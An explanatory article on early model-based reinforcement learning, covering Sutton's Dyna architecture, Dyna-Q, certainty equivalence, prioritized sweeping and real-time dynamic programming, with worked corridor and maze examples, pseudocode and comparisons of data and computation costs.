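# Dyna, PILCO and early model-based reinforcement learning

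## Learning from the world and learning from a model of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict what its actions do, and trains partly or wholly on those predictions. In 1990 Richard Sutton of GTE Laboratories introduced the Dyna architecture, in which an agent learns from both real experience and experience generated by its learned model. In 2011 Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published PILCO, which fits a probabilistic model to a few trials on a physical system and trains its controller on that model alone. Such methods matter most where trials are slow, expensive or wear out the machine.

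### A robot on a short track

A small robot sits on a track with three positions, numbered 1 to 3, and a charging dock just beyond position 3. The robot's position is the *state*. At each step it takes one of two *actions*, forward or back, and moves one place, except that going back from position 1 leaves it where it was. It receives a *reward* of 1 for entering the dock, which ends the trial, and 0 for any other step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy on this track is to always go forward.

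Comparing policies requires weighing reward now against reward later, usually with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), describes several ways to interpret γ, including as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. A robot that drives forward from position 3 earns a reward of 1 at once. If γ is 0.9, the same reward is worth 0.9 from position 2 and 0.81 from position 1. These numbers form a *value function*, an estimate of the total future reward from each state. The agent has to consider rewards up to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is ten steps when γ is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99.

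In real systems, the same action in the same state can lead to different next states, so the standard description uses probabilities. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s. When the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

### Dynamic programming needs the whole model

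The best achievable values, written V\*, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The value of a state equals the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads, averaged over the possible next states. At position 2, going forward is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going back is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the best action is to go forward and the value of position 2 is 0.9.

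V\* appears on both sides of the equation, so the equation doesn't give its value directly. Dynamic programming is a family of methods for solving it, and value iteration is the simplest. It starts from any guess, such as zero for every state, computes the right-hand side for every state, replaces the old values with the results, and repeats. On the track, the first sweep raises position 3 to 1 and leaves the others at zero. The second raises position 2 to 0.9, the third raises position 1 to 0.81, and after that nothing changes. A *backup* is one such replacement, which computes a state's value estimate from a reward and the estimated value of the next state. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the computation in a sweep grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states, unless each action has only a few possible outcomes.

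The robot has not moved during any of this, because value iteration is pure calculation. It requires T and R for every state and action in advance. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, one of the 1990 papers on Dyna, likewise describes dynamic programming as a way to compute optimal behaviour from a complete model of the task, not as a way of learning.

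### Q-learning needs no model

Christopher Watkins's Q-learning, from a 1989 Cambridge thesis, does without T and R. It keeps a *Q-value* for each pair of state and action, an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action first and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′. It then calculates an error δ and uses it to change one number:

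$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The error δ is the gap between what the agent has just observed and what it previously estimated, and the learning rate α sets how much of that gap to close. Dynamic programming averages over all possible next states, while Q-learning uses the one that occurred and averages over many repetitions. Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the Q-values converge to the correct ones with probability 1. Their proof requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state, that the learning rates shrink on a suitable schedule, and that a table store each Q-value separately.

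Q-learning converges in the limit, but it can waste a lot of experience on the way. If the robot starts at position 1 with every Q-value at zero and α at 1, the first trial changes only one entry, the value of going forward from position 3, however the robot wanders. If it then drives straight to the dock each time, the second trial corrects the value for position 2 and the third corrects the value for position 1. A track of a hundred positions would take a hundred trials, even though the first trial passed through every position and provided all the information needed to work out the other values.

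Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts dynamic programming, which updates all states and actions in each sweep and converges at a geometric rate, with reinforcement learning, which updates only the current state and action from a sample. Each reinforcement learning update takes far less computation, but the guaranteed convergence rate is slower (sublinear).

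### Two uses for the same transition

Each *real step*, one transition in the world, gives the agent a record of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The agent can apply the Q-learning update to that record and then discard it, or it can use the record to improve a *dynamics model*, a learned function that predicts the next state, and often the reward, from a state and an action. For a small table, fitting the model mostly means counting how often each action led to each outcome. The agent can then run value iteration on the fitted model, or apply Q-learning to *simulated steps*, the transitions that the model predicts. After one full run down the hundred-position track, a robot with such a table could calculate every value on the route without moving again.

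Control engineers named these two routes before reinforcement learning researchers took up the question. An indirect method identifies a model of the system and derives the control rule from it, while a direct method adjusts the control rule without forming a model. The corresponding terms in reinforcement learning are model-based and model-free. Sutton, Barto and Williams, in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control* (1992), classed Q-learning as a direct method and recommended it because it needs little computation. An indirect method has to solve a whole control problem again whenever its estimates change. This is easy in linear regulation tasks, so the choice of method hardly matters there, but it takes a great deal of computation in nonlinear optimal control, where a direct method needs far less at each step.

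Kaelbling and colleagues made the opposite case, based on how much data the methods need. Model-free methods use very little computation per experience, but they use data extremely inefficiently, so learning a model is worthwhile when computation is plentiful and real experience is hard to get. In their survey, Q-learning took 531,000 steps to converge on a grid maze of 3,277 cells. Simulating that many steps takes a trivial amount of computing, but a physical robot making one move per second would need about six days of nonstop operation, and would spend much of that time carrying out bad policies.

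An agent can learn a good policy from an inaccurate model. Kearns and Singh's *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms* (1998) showed this under the idealised assumption that the agent can sample every action in every state equally often. For a fixed accuracy, a variant of Q-learning and the indirect method both reach a near-optimal policy after on the order of N log N transitions, where N is the number of states. The indirect method needs fewer transitions only by a logarithmic factor in the accuracy. Its model is built from only about log N samples per action in each state, so most of the possible transitions never appear in it. The policy is still good because value iteration needs only a roughly correct *average* value of the next state, and estimating that takes far fewer samples than estimating each transition probability. Defenders of direct methods had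 long argued that an accurate model takes more experience to learn than a good policy does, but at least in this setting, the indirect method doesn't need an accurate model.

Kearns and Singh's bounds leave out how the data requirement grows as the agent looks further ahead. In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) derived this growth, also for an agent that can sample any state and action at will. Q-learning's requirement grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ), while the theoretical minimum for any method grows with the third power, which model-based methods attain. At γ = 0.99, Q-learning therefore needs about a hundred times as much data, ignoring constants and logarithms. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to overestimation, because the maximum in the update tends to select whichever Q-value happens to be too high. They also note that a variance-reduced form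 of Q-learning attains the third power. The proven gap is therefore due to the plain update rule rather than the lack of a model.

### Certainty equivalence

The simplest way to use a fitted model is to plan as if it were correct. Kalyanakrishnan, Shah and Guguloth (2025), in *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL*, define the certainty-equivalence method as finding the model under which the observed transitions are most likely, then adopting a policy that is optimal for that model. For a tabular model, the most likely transition probabilities are the observed frequencies, so an outcome that occurred on the only attempt gets probability 1, the same as one that occurred on all of a thousand attempts.

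To see what can go wrong, suppose the robot has a third action at position 1, a jump that either lands it in the dock or leaves it where it was. If the jump works half the time, jumping until it succeeds is worth about 0.91, against 0.81 for driving. But if the first jump fails, the chance of success in the fitted model is zero. The optimal policy for that model is to drive, so the robot never jumps again and never gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. A lucky first jump does less harm. Suppose the jump works only one time in five, which makes driving the better choice, but the first attempt succeeds. The chance of success in the fitted model is then 100%, so the robot keeps jumping. If it refits the model after every attempt, though, three failures in a row are enough to make it drive instead.

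Gullapalli and Barto, in *Convergence of Indirect Adaptive Asynchronous Value Iteration Algorithms* (1993), proved that value iteration on continually updated model estimates reaches the optimal values, provided the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the estimates converge to the truth. The robot that gave up jumping breaks the first condition. They acknowledged but did not resolve the conflict between trying every action to identify the system and choosing the action that currently looks best to control it well.

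Kaelbling and colleagues raised further objections to the version of certainty equivalence in which the agent explores first, fits a model once and then acts. Random exploration can be dangerous or extremely slow. In an n-state chain devised by Steven Whitehead, a random explorer takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps to first reach the goal, while an agent that assumes any untried action leads straight to the goal needs only about n². If the environment changes after the learning phase, the agent keeps following a policy computed for the old one. Refitting the model and recomputing the policy at every step makes very good use of the data, but requires an extreme amount of computation even for fairly small problems.

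Watkins and Dayan observed that an agent that remembers its transitions can apply the Q-learning update to each of them more than once. The more often it does so, the more its Q-values reflect the particular sample it collected, and with endless reuse it reaches certainty equivalence without ever building an explicit model. Dyna falls between plain Q-learning and this extreme, making a limited number of simulated updates after each real step.

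### Precursors, and three costs

Sutton presented Dyna as a new arrangement of old ideas. The oldest idea the Dyna papers credit comes from the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an animal or a person carries in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions, and can test alternatives on that model before acting. He compared this to engineering. The designers of the liner *Queen Mary* tested a model in a tank because it was cheaper and more convenient than a ship, and an engineer who can think through a bridge's design does not have to build several bridges and test each by sending a train over it.

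Sutton and Andrew Barto published work closer to Dyna in 1981, on a learning system with an internal model of its world. Paul Werbos argued in 1987 for building AI systems that approximate dynamic programming. In 1989 Steven Whitehead and Dana Ballard reported results from a reinforcement learner that used a world model for planning. Sutton's 1990 paper names all three as predecessors.

Craik also saw that a working model differs from the thing it imitates, so it is bound to break down somewhere. An agent that trains on its own predictions still needs some *real data*, measured in real steps or in seconds on the machine, and a method that needs little is called *sample-efficient*. The agent also needs *computation* to fit the model and perform backups from simulated steps, along with memory to hold the model and the values. And it risks *error*, since a policy can get high reward in the model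 and much less in the world. Error that comes from treating one learned model as if it were certainly correct, as certainty equivalence does, is called *model bias*.

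## The Dyna loop, step by step

Between real steps, a Dyna agent learns from experience simulated by its dynamics model, using the same learning rule that it applies to real experience. In *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (1990), Sutton presented Dyna as a class of architectures that share this loop but can use different learning rules and kinds of model.

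### One rule for real and simulated steps

Each pass through the loop has five lines:

1. Look up an action *a* for the current state *s* and carry it out.
2. Observe the reward *r* and the next state *s′*.
3. Apply a reinforcement learning rule to this transition.
4. Update the dynamics model with the same transition.
5. Repeat *K* times: pick a state and an action, take the model's prediction of the reward and the next state, and apply the rule from line 3 to the predicted transition.

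With *K* at zero, the model has no effect and the agent is an ordinary model-free learner. With *K* at 100, it learns from a hundred simulated steps for every real one. Sutton wrote the loop more compactly, with a switch at the top that makes the next step either real or simulated. The two kinds of step are handled the same way, except that a real step updates the model and has to start from wherever the agent is, while a simulated step can start anywhere.

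Dyna plans by looking one action ahead in each simulated step, without searching through sequences of actions. In a maze with four possible moves and a shortest route of 14 steps, there are about 268 million sequences of that length. Dyna's one-step updates eventually give the same result as a search of any depth, because the value of the next state already accounts for the rewards that come after it. Sutton called this *relaxation planning*. The agent can interrupt planning at any point and resume later, since all the results are in the stored values and policy.

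### Dyna-AHC keeps a policy and a value function

Sutton's maze experiment used a version named Dyna-AHC, or Dyna-PI in the longer 1990 paper. AHC stands for adaptive heuristic critic, an earlier reinforcement learning design by Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson. PI stands for policy iteration, the dynamic programming method this version approximates. Policy iteration calculates how much reward the current policy earns from each state, changes the policy to favour actions that lead to more reward, and repeats.

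Dyna-AHC does both jobs a little at a time and stores the results separately. Its value function e(s) estimates the future reward from state s under the current policy. The policy itself holds a tendency to choose each action in each state. After every transition, real or simulated, the agent computes one error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma\, e(s') - e(s)$$

The agent moves e(s) towards r + γe(s′), which makes the error δ smaller the next time. It also uses δ to adjust the policy. A positive δ means the step turned out better than e(s) predicted, so the agent becomes more likely to take action a in state s. A negative δ makes it less likely to do so.

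On the three-position track, with the values already correct, going back from position 2 gives an error of 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or −0.171, so the robot becomes less likely to go back. Going forward gives an error of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9, or zero, so the policy doesn't change.

In Dyna-AHC, the agent is free to pick the state for a simulated step, but it must use an action that the current policy would choose, because e(s) describes that policy.

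### Dyna-Q keeps one table

Dyna-Q replaces the two structures with a single table of Q-values and uses Watkins's Q-learning rule for every update. That rule takes the maximum over the actions available in the next state, so it estimates the value of the best behaviour regardless of how the agent chose the action it is updating. A simulated step can therefore start from any state and any action. In its simplest form, Dyna-Q looks like this:

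```
set Q(s, a) = 0 for every state s and action a
start with an empty Model

repeat:
    s = current state
    a = usually the action with the highest Q(s, a),
        occasionally a random one
    carry out a; observe reward r and next state s'
    Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s', ·) − Q(s, a) ]
    Model(s, a) = (r, s')

    repeat K times:
        pick a random pair (s, a) from those stored in Model
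        (r, s') = Model(s, a)
        Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s', ·) − Q(s, a) ]
```

The same update appears twice. Without the inner loop and the line that fills the model, the algorithm is plain Q-learning. Sutton described Dyna-Q's data structures as less familiar than Dyna-PI's, but considered the algorithm "arguably simpler to implement and use" and found it easier to adapt to changing environments.

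The model in this listing is a lookup table that stores only the most recent outcome of each action in each state. This is enough when the same action in the same state always has the same result. Where results vary, the agent has to keep counts instead. The more general form of Dyna that Kaelbling and colleagues described does this and computes its backups from the estimated averages.

Sutton's 1990 version of Dyna-Q began with a model in which any action the agent had never tried earned no reward and left the state unchanged, so simulated steps could include untried actions. Sutton needed to simulate these actions for his exploration bonus, an extra reward in the update for actions the agent had not tried recently.

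### A corridor with five states

Suppose an agent starts in state 1 of a corridor with states numbered 1 to 5. It gets a reward of 1 for entering state 5, which ends the trial, and nothing for any other step. The discount factor is 0.9, the step size α is 1, and every Q-value starts at zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent walks right at every step.

As on the three-position track, learning from real steps alone moves the reward's influence back one state per trial, so state 1 gets its correct value of 0.729 only on the fourth:

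| Experience so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 real trial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 real trials | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 real trials | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 real trials | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 real trial, then simulated backups of states 3, 2 and 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The last row shows the effect of adding a model, which contains all four moves after one trial. The agent simulates the move from 3 to 4 and computes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. It then simulates the move from 2 to 3, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the move from 1 to 2, which gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. Four real steps and three simulated ones produce the same table as sixteen real steps.

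The three backups have to come in that order. If the agent simulates states 1, 2 and then 3, the first two backups change nothing because the next state's value is still zero, and only state 3 improves. Dyna-Q picks its simulated steps at random. With four moves in the model, it takes an average of four draws to pick state 3, four more to pick state 2 and four more to pick state 1, so the whole sequence takes an average of twelve. If the agent had also tried going left everywhere on its first trial, the model would hold eight moves and the average would be 24. Random choice therefore wastes most of the simulated steps even in a tiny corridor, and choosing them well became a separate research problem called *search control*.

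A smaller step size makes the model more useful. With α at 0.1, the first backup of state 4 raises its value only to 0.1, and it takes 29 backups to pass 0.95. A model-free agent that uses each transition once would need 29 real transitions into state 5, while Dyna-Q needs only one and can then do the other 28 backups from the model.

### The 1990 maze

Sutton tested Dyna-AHC on a 6-by-9 grid with some cells blocked. The agent could move up, down, left or right, and stayed where it was if it hit a barrier or the edge. Entering the goal earned a reward of 1 and returned the agent to the start, while all other moves earned nothing. The agent could tell every cell apart but started without knowing the layout or where the goal was.

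Sutton ran the system with *K* at 0, 10 and 100 and averaged each learning curve over 100 runs. The number of steps per trial fell sharply even at *K* = 0, where the agent learned by trial and error alone, but it fell much faster with planning. At *K* = 100, the agent was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip from start to goal.

Sutton also drew the policies of two agents halfway through their second trial. The agent with *K* = 0 had learned only which way to move in the cell next to the goal. The agent with *K* = 100 had a policy covering a large part of the maze, and by the end of the trial that policy would extend almost back to the start.

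Both agents had learned only one step by the end of the first trial. Until the agent first enters the goal, its model contains no rewards, so simulated steps leave all its value estimates at zero. The planning agent built its policy during the second trial, while it was still wandering near the start.

The corridor arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how quickly this can happen. The maze has 47 open cells with four moves each, which makes 188 cell-move pairs. After the first trial, the agent still has to learn 13 steps of the 14-step route. If it picks pairs at random and uses a step size of 1, it needs about 13 × 188, or roughly 2,400, simulated steps to work back along a single route. That takes about 24 real steps at *K* = 100 and about 240 at *K* = 10.

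Dyna-Q behaves similarly on this maze. In a test averaged over 30 runs, with a step size of 0.1, it took about 25 trials to reach near-optimal performance at *K* = 0, about five at *K* = 5 and three at *K* = 50. The first trial took about 1,700 steps at every setting, because planning didn't help the agent until it had reached the goal once.

These curves measure learning in trials, so they don't show the extra computation. At *K* = 100, the agent does 101 updates for each real step. In Kaelbling and colleagues' 3,277-cell maze, Dyna needed 62,000 steps and Q-learning needed 531,000, but Dyna used 3,055,000 backups, about six times as much computation as Q-learning. A robot making one move per second would need about 17 hours of practice with Dyna, compared with six days with Q-learning.

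The maze also favours Dyna. Moves always have the same result, so the model can record a move perfectly after one observation. The agent at *K* = 0 is a weak baseline, because its learning rule passes value back only one step at a time. Model-free methods that spread a reward over many earlier steps would have learned more from the first trial. The experiment shows that a model can make up for a slow learning rule, but it doesn't show how much of the gain requires a model.

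### Acting without waiting for the plan

*Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping* (Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2012) summed up the Dyna architecture in two ideas: planning is learning from imaginary transitions "as if they had actually occurred", and planning, acting and learning all run continually, as fast as they can, without waiting for each other.

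When a Dyna agent has to act, it looks up the best action in its table or policy, which takes the same short time whether planning has finished or barely started. In *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming* (1991), Sutton described the result as a reactive system that acts with minimal delay while planning gradually improves its reactions. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes Dyna as *background planning*, in contrast to methods that plan with the model at the moment of decision.

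On an ordinary computer, the three processes have to share each time step, and *K* determines how they divide it. Kaelbling and colleagues suggested choosing *K* based on the relative speeds of computing and acting. If a computer can do a thousand backups per second, *K* can be nearly 1,000 for a robot that acts once a second, but at most ten for a controller that has to act every hundredth of a second.

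Because the agent reacts quickly, it sometimes acts before it has finished planning. In the corridor, if it has simulated only the move from state 3 when the second trial begins, its Q-values in state 1 are still zero, so it has no reason to go right. Its model already contains everything needed to find the way, however. An agent that searched the model before moving would go straight to state 5, though in a large problem the search might take far too long.

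Dyna also needs more memory than an agent that searches from scratch before each action, because besides the model it must store the results of its planning for every state in which it may later have to act. In the maze, Dyna-Q stores 188 Q-values, plus a predicted reward and a predicted next cell for each of the 188 state-action pairs. That makes 564 numbers, three times as many as plain Q-learning stores. A model that counts outcomes could need far more, since each pair might lead to any of the 47 cells, giving up to 8,836 possible transitions. Most of these never occur in a maze, where a move leads to a neighbouring cell or leaves the agent where it is, but in a system with widely varying outcomes the model can take more memory than everything else the agent stores.

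### Optimal for the model

For a table of states and actions, Watkins and Dayan's theorem still applies, under the same conditions, when the transitions come from the model instead of the world. Planning with simulated steps therefore converges to the optimal Q-values. Value iteration would give the same result, but the agent gets there without sweeping through all the states.

Planning converges to the model's optimal values, which may differ from the true ones. Suppose the corridor has a door in state 1 that leads straight to state 5, and the agent has never tried it. Using the door would earn the reward at once, so the true value of state 1 is 1. The model contains only the moves the agent has made, so planning converges to 0.729. A larger *K* makes the agent reach 0.729 sooner but doesn't raise the value further. Planning also converges to 0.729 if the model assumes, as Sutton's did,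 that an untried action leaves the state unchanged.

A false entry in the model can do more damage than a missing one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which presents Dyna as the classical template for many modern model-based methods, warns that an agent with an incorrect transition in its model may reinforce a wrong value many times. A model-free agent learns from a freak event once, but a Dyna-Q agent stores it as the expected outcome for that state and action. It then relearns the event each time it draws that pair, until it takes the action in that state again in the real world. At *K* = 100, simulated updates outnumber real ones a hundred to one, so the occasional real update does little to correct the values.

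The guarantee therefore applies to the world only once the model is correct, so the agent must never stop trying every action in every state, as Gullapalli and Barto also required.

Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues extended part of the theory beyond tables. They described each state by a list of numbers, its feature vector φ, and used a linear model. A matrix F predicts the next feature vector as Fφ, and a vector b predicts the reward as bᵀφ. The value estimate is also linear, θᵀφ, and planning adjusts the weights θ. For a fixed policy, they proved that the simulated updates converge to

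$$\theta = (I - \gamma F^{\top})^{-1} b$$

where I is the identity matrix. If each corridor state has its own feature, this formula gives 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the values in the table above. The proof requires that F not expand feature vectors too strongly (its numerical radius, a measure of how much it can stretch them, must be at most 1). It also requires that the simulated starting points cover every direction in the feature space. Beyond that, the choice of starting points has no effect on the final answer, though it can affect how quickly planning gets there. This is reassuring, because the corresponding model-free rule can diverge when an agent trains on states in different proportions from those in which they naturally occur.

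The same analysis shows that when F and b are the best linear fit to a set of observed transitions, unlimited planning reaches the same solution as least-squares temporal-difference learning, which computes the weights directly from those transitions. In this setting, planning with the model therefore gains nothing over a sufficiently thorough method that uses the same data without simulated steps. Dyna's advantage is over learners that use each transition once and discard it. Its small updates also let the agent keep acting while it works towards the same solution.

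### The limits Sutton listed

In the first papers, Sutton treated tables as a limitation of the experiments, not of the architecture. Neural networks or decision trees could replace the tables, although the existing convergence theory didn't directly cover these alternatives. By 1991 he was more cautious. Large tasks require *supervised learning*, which fits a general function to examples of inputs and correct outputs, and in *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming* Sutton called its capabilities "a significant limitation of the approach". A Dyna agent without tables relies on such functions for its model, its values and often its policy. A backup of state 3 in a table changes only the value of state 3, but in a neural network it can also change the values of states that the agent wasn't trying to update.

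Generalisation would also let an agent plan for states it has never visited. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* points out that Dyna typically simulates only from states the agent has already visited, which can leave the agent poorly prepared for situations unlike those in its training.

Another limit is that Dyna's planning is *flat*, meaning that every simulated step covers one basic action. In the corridor, value took three backups to travel from state 4 to state 1. If the basic actions were muscle movements and the task were a journey to another city, value would have to travel back through an enormous number of steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) later addressed this with *options*, which are policies that an agent follows for a period of time, such as picking up an object or going to lunch. An agent can use options in planning and in Q-learning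 just as it uses single actions. With an option for walking to the end of the corridor, it could compute the value of state 1 in one backup, as 0.9³ × 1 = 0.729.

Dyna also assumes that the agent can observe the full state. Suppose the robot's sensors give the same reading in states 2 and 4. The agent then has one table entry for both states. After it moves right from state 4, its model predicts a reward for going right whenever that reading appears, including in state 2, where the move only leads to state 3. Extra planning can't separate the two states. The agent would need some memory of where it had been.

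Finally, Dyna works towards one fixed goal. Its Q-values measure future reward under a single definition of reward, so they become useless if the goal moves to the other end of the corridor. The model still correctly predicts where each move leads, so the agent could use it to plan a new route without exploring again. But the new values would overwrite the old ones, and the agent would have to plan again whenever the goal moved back.

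## Choosing the simulated steps, and the comparison with replayed data

After one trip down the five-state corridor, a Dyna-Q agent could carry the reward back to state 1 with three backups in the right order, but if it draws its simulated steps at random, it needs twelve on average. With N moves in the model, random choice takes an average of N × (N − 1) simulated steps. For a corridor of 100 moves, that average is 9,900, of which 99 change a value.

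The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* describes one approach to search control: working backwards from states whose values have changed. Whether a state's value rises or falls, the backups worth making are those for actions that lead into that state.

### Prioritized sweeping

Two pairs of researchers independently turned this idea into an algorithm. *Prioritized Sweeping* (Moore and Atkeson, 1993) gave it the name most people now use. *Efficient Learning and Planning Within the Dyna Framework* (Peng and Williams, 1993) presented a very similar method, known as Queue-Dyna.

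Prioritized sweeping adds two records to the model. One lists each state's *predecessors*, the states from which the agent has moved to it. The other is a *priority queue*, a waiting list of states ordered by how much their values might change.

```
after each real step (s, a, r, s'):
    update the model's estimates T and R for (s, a)
    add s to the predecessors of s'
    put s at the top of the queue

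    repeat up to K times, while the queue is not empty:
        remove the state x with the highest priority
        old = V(x)
        V(x) = max over a of [ R(x, a) + γ Σ T(x, a, y) V(y) ]
        change = | V(x) − old |
        for each predecessor p of x:
            priority = change × largest T(p, a, x) over all a
            if priority > threshold, and p is not already
               on the queue with a higher priority:
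                put p on the queue with this priority
```

The sum runs over all next states y. The priority reflects how much a change in x could affect a predecessor p. If a move from p reaches x one time in ten, the change affects that move's value a tenth as much as it would if the move always reached x.

In the corridor, the agent's first entry into state 5 puts state 4 at the top of the queue. The value of state 4 rises from 0 to 1, so state 3 joins the queue with priority 1. The value of state 3 then rises to 0.9, which adds state 2 to the queue, and the value of state 2 rises to 0.81, which adds state 1. Four backups make every value correct before the second trial begins. If the agent had also tried going left in every state, state 4 would be a predecessor of state 3, state 3 of state 2, and so on, and the agent would make four more backups that change nothing. The total would then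 be eight backups, compared with about 25 with random draws.

The threshold keeps negligible changes off the queue, but it can also cut a sweep short. In a corridor of 100 moves with γ at 0.9, a threshold of 0.001 stops the sweep about two-thirds of the way back to the start.

When a real step turns out as the model predicted, the backup of s changes nothing, and the agent spends its remaining backups on states left in the queue from earlier steps. After a surprising step, most of the computation goes to the consequences of the surprise. The queue can also hold state-action pairs, each ranked by how much backing it up now would change its Q-value. On mazes of 47 to 6,016 states, with at most five updates per real step, agents using this kind of ordering typically needed only a fifth to a tenth as many updates as Dyna-Q to reach the optimal solution.

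### How much data and time it saved

*Memory-based Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter account of the algorithm by Moore and Atkeson, first tests it on prediction alone. They generated random systems of 500 states in which every path eventually stops in a black or a white end state. The task was to estimate, for each state, the probability of stopping in a white one. They compared the algorithm with temporal differencing, which adjusts an estimate after each transition and then discards the transition, and with the classical method, which refits the model and solves the full set of equations after every observation.

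After 300 seconds of computing, the average error over ten systems was 0.079 for temporal differencing, 0.23 for the classical method and 0.021 for prioritized sweeping. The classical method used its data far better than temporal differencing but processed much less of it. In one run, it had processed about 1,000 observations when temporal differencing had processed 250,000. Given 100,000 observations and as much time as needed, prioritized sweeping and the classical method both had an error of 0.024. The timed comparison favors temporal differencing because data arrives as fast as the computer can process it, which is much faster than it would arrive from a robot.

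Moore and Atkeson then compared prioritized sweeping and Dyna in mazes, giving both the same optimistic treatment of untried actions and ten backups per real step. In a maze of 4,528 states, prioritized sweeping needed 59,000 real steps before 98% of its decisions were optimal, and Dyna needed 245,000. In a maze of 117 states, Dyna was slightly ahead, with 900 steps against 1,200. The advantage of prioritized sweeping also shrank when the mazes were noisy. With half of the agent's moves randomly corrupted, prioritized sweeping needed 200,000 steps in the 4,528-state maze and Dyna needed 310,000. In a noisy maze, the agent has to observe each move repeatedly, however the backups are ordered.

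Their hardest task was to slide and rotate a rod through a cluttered space with about 15,000 states:

| Method | Backups allowed per real step | Real steps | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic Dyna | 100 | 55,000 | 1,500 seconds |
| Optimistic Dyna | 2,000 | 21,000 | 2,900 seconds |
| Prioritized sweeping | 100 | 14,000 | 330 seconds |
| Prioritized sweeping | 2,000 | 13,500 | no increase |

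Doing twenty times as many backups cut the data Dyna needed by more than half, but it barely helped prioritized sweeping. With 100 backups per step, prioritized sweeping had already learned nearly all it could from its observations. Moore and Atkeson conjectured that full dynamic programming after every step, which would have taken days, would do little better. More computation reduces the need for real experience only until the agent has learned everything it can from the data it has.

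Kaelbling and colleagues also ran prioritized sweeping on their 3,277-cell maze. The last column follows from their counts, and gives the price in computation of each real step saved:

| Method | Real steps | Backups | Extra backups per real step saved, compared with Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 531,000 | 531,000 | – |
| Dyna | 62,000 | 3,055,000 | 5.4 |
| Prioritized sweeping | 28,000 | 1,010,000 | 0.95 |

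Dyna beats Q-learning on total time if a real step takes more than about five times as long as a backup. Prioritized sweeping does so if a real step takes at least about as long as a backup, which is true of almost any physical machine. A robot making one move per second would finish in under eight hours with prioritized sweeping and in 17 hours with Dyna. The backups take about the same amount of computation in this maze, because each compares four numbers, but prioritized sweeping also has to keep its queue in order. These figures come from a single maze without noise, the setting that suits prioritized sweeping best.

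The predecessor lists also take memory, since they record the observed transitions a second time, indexed by the state each transition leads to. In principle, a model of N states could need N² entries. Moore and Atkeson replied that the agent stores only transitions it has experienced, and that many physical systems would wear out before producing enough transitions to fill the memory.

A full backup can also be wasteful when an action has many possible results. Averaging over 100 results takes about 100 times as much computation as simulating one. If the results are equally likely and the values of the next states are already correct, ten simulated steps remove about two-thirds of the error with a tenth of the computation of a full backup. In *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups* (2013), van Seijen and Sutton split the full backup into pieces, one for each possible next state,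 each weighted by that state's estimated probability, so that an agent can do the most important pieces first.

### Simulating along trajectories

Working backwards from a change can lead an agent to back up states it will never need. Another approach is to start simulated trials where real trials start, follow the current policy through the model, and back up each state along the way. In 1995, Barto, Bradtke and Singh analysed a method of this kind called *real-time dynamic programming*. It uses the same backup as value iteration but applies it only to states on real or simulated trajectories.

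They proved that the method can find an optimal policy without visiting every state, which ordinary value iteration cannot do. The proof requires that every step has a negative reward, that some policy is certain to reach a goal, and that the initial values are at least as high as the true ones. An agent that starts with values that are too high keeps trying a promising route until its backups correct the route's value, so it can safely ignore states that look poor even with optimistic values.

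A simulated racetrack had 9,115 reachable states, but an optimal driver would enter only 599 of them. Value iteration took about 253,000 backups to converge, while real-time dynamic programming took about 128,000 and never backed up some 290 of the states. Part of this difference came from the stopping rule. The policy from value iteration was already close to optimal after 137,000 backups, but the algorithm continued because its values were still changing.

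In tests on randomly generated problems with 1,000 states, backups along trajectories that followed the current policy improved it faster at first but more slowly later, because they kept returning to states whose values were already right. The early advantage lasted much longer in problems with 10,000 states and one possible result for each action.

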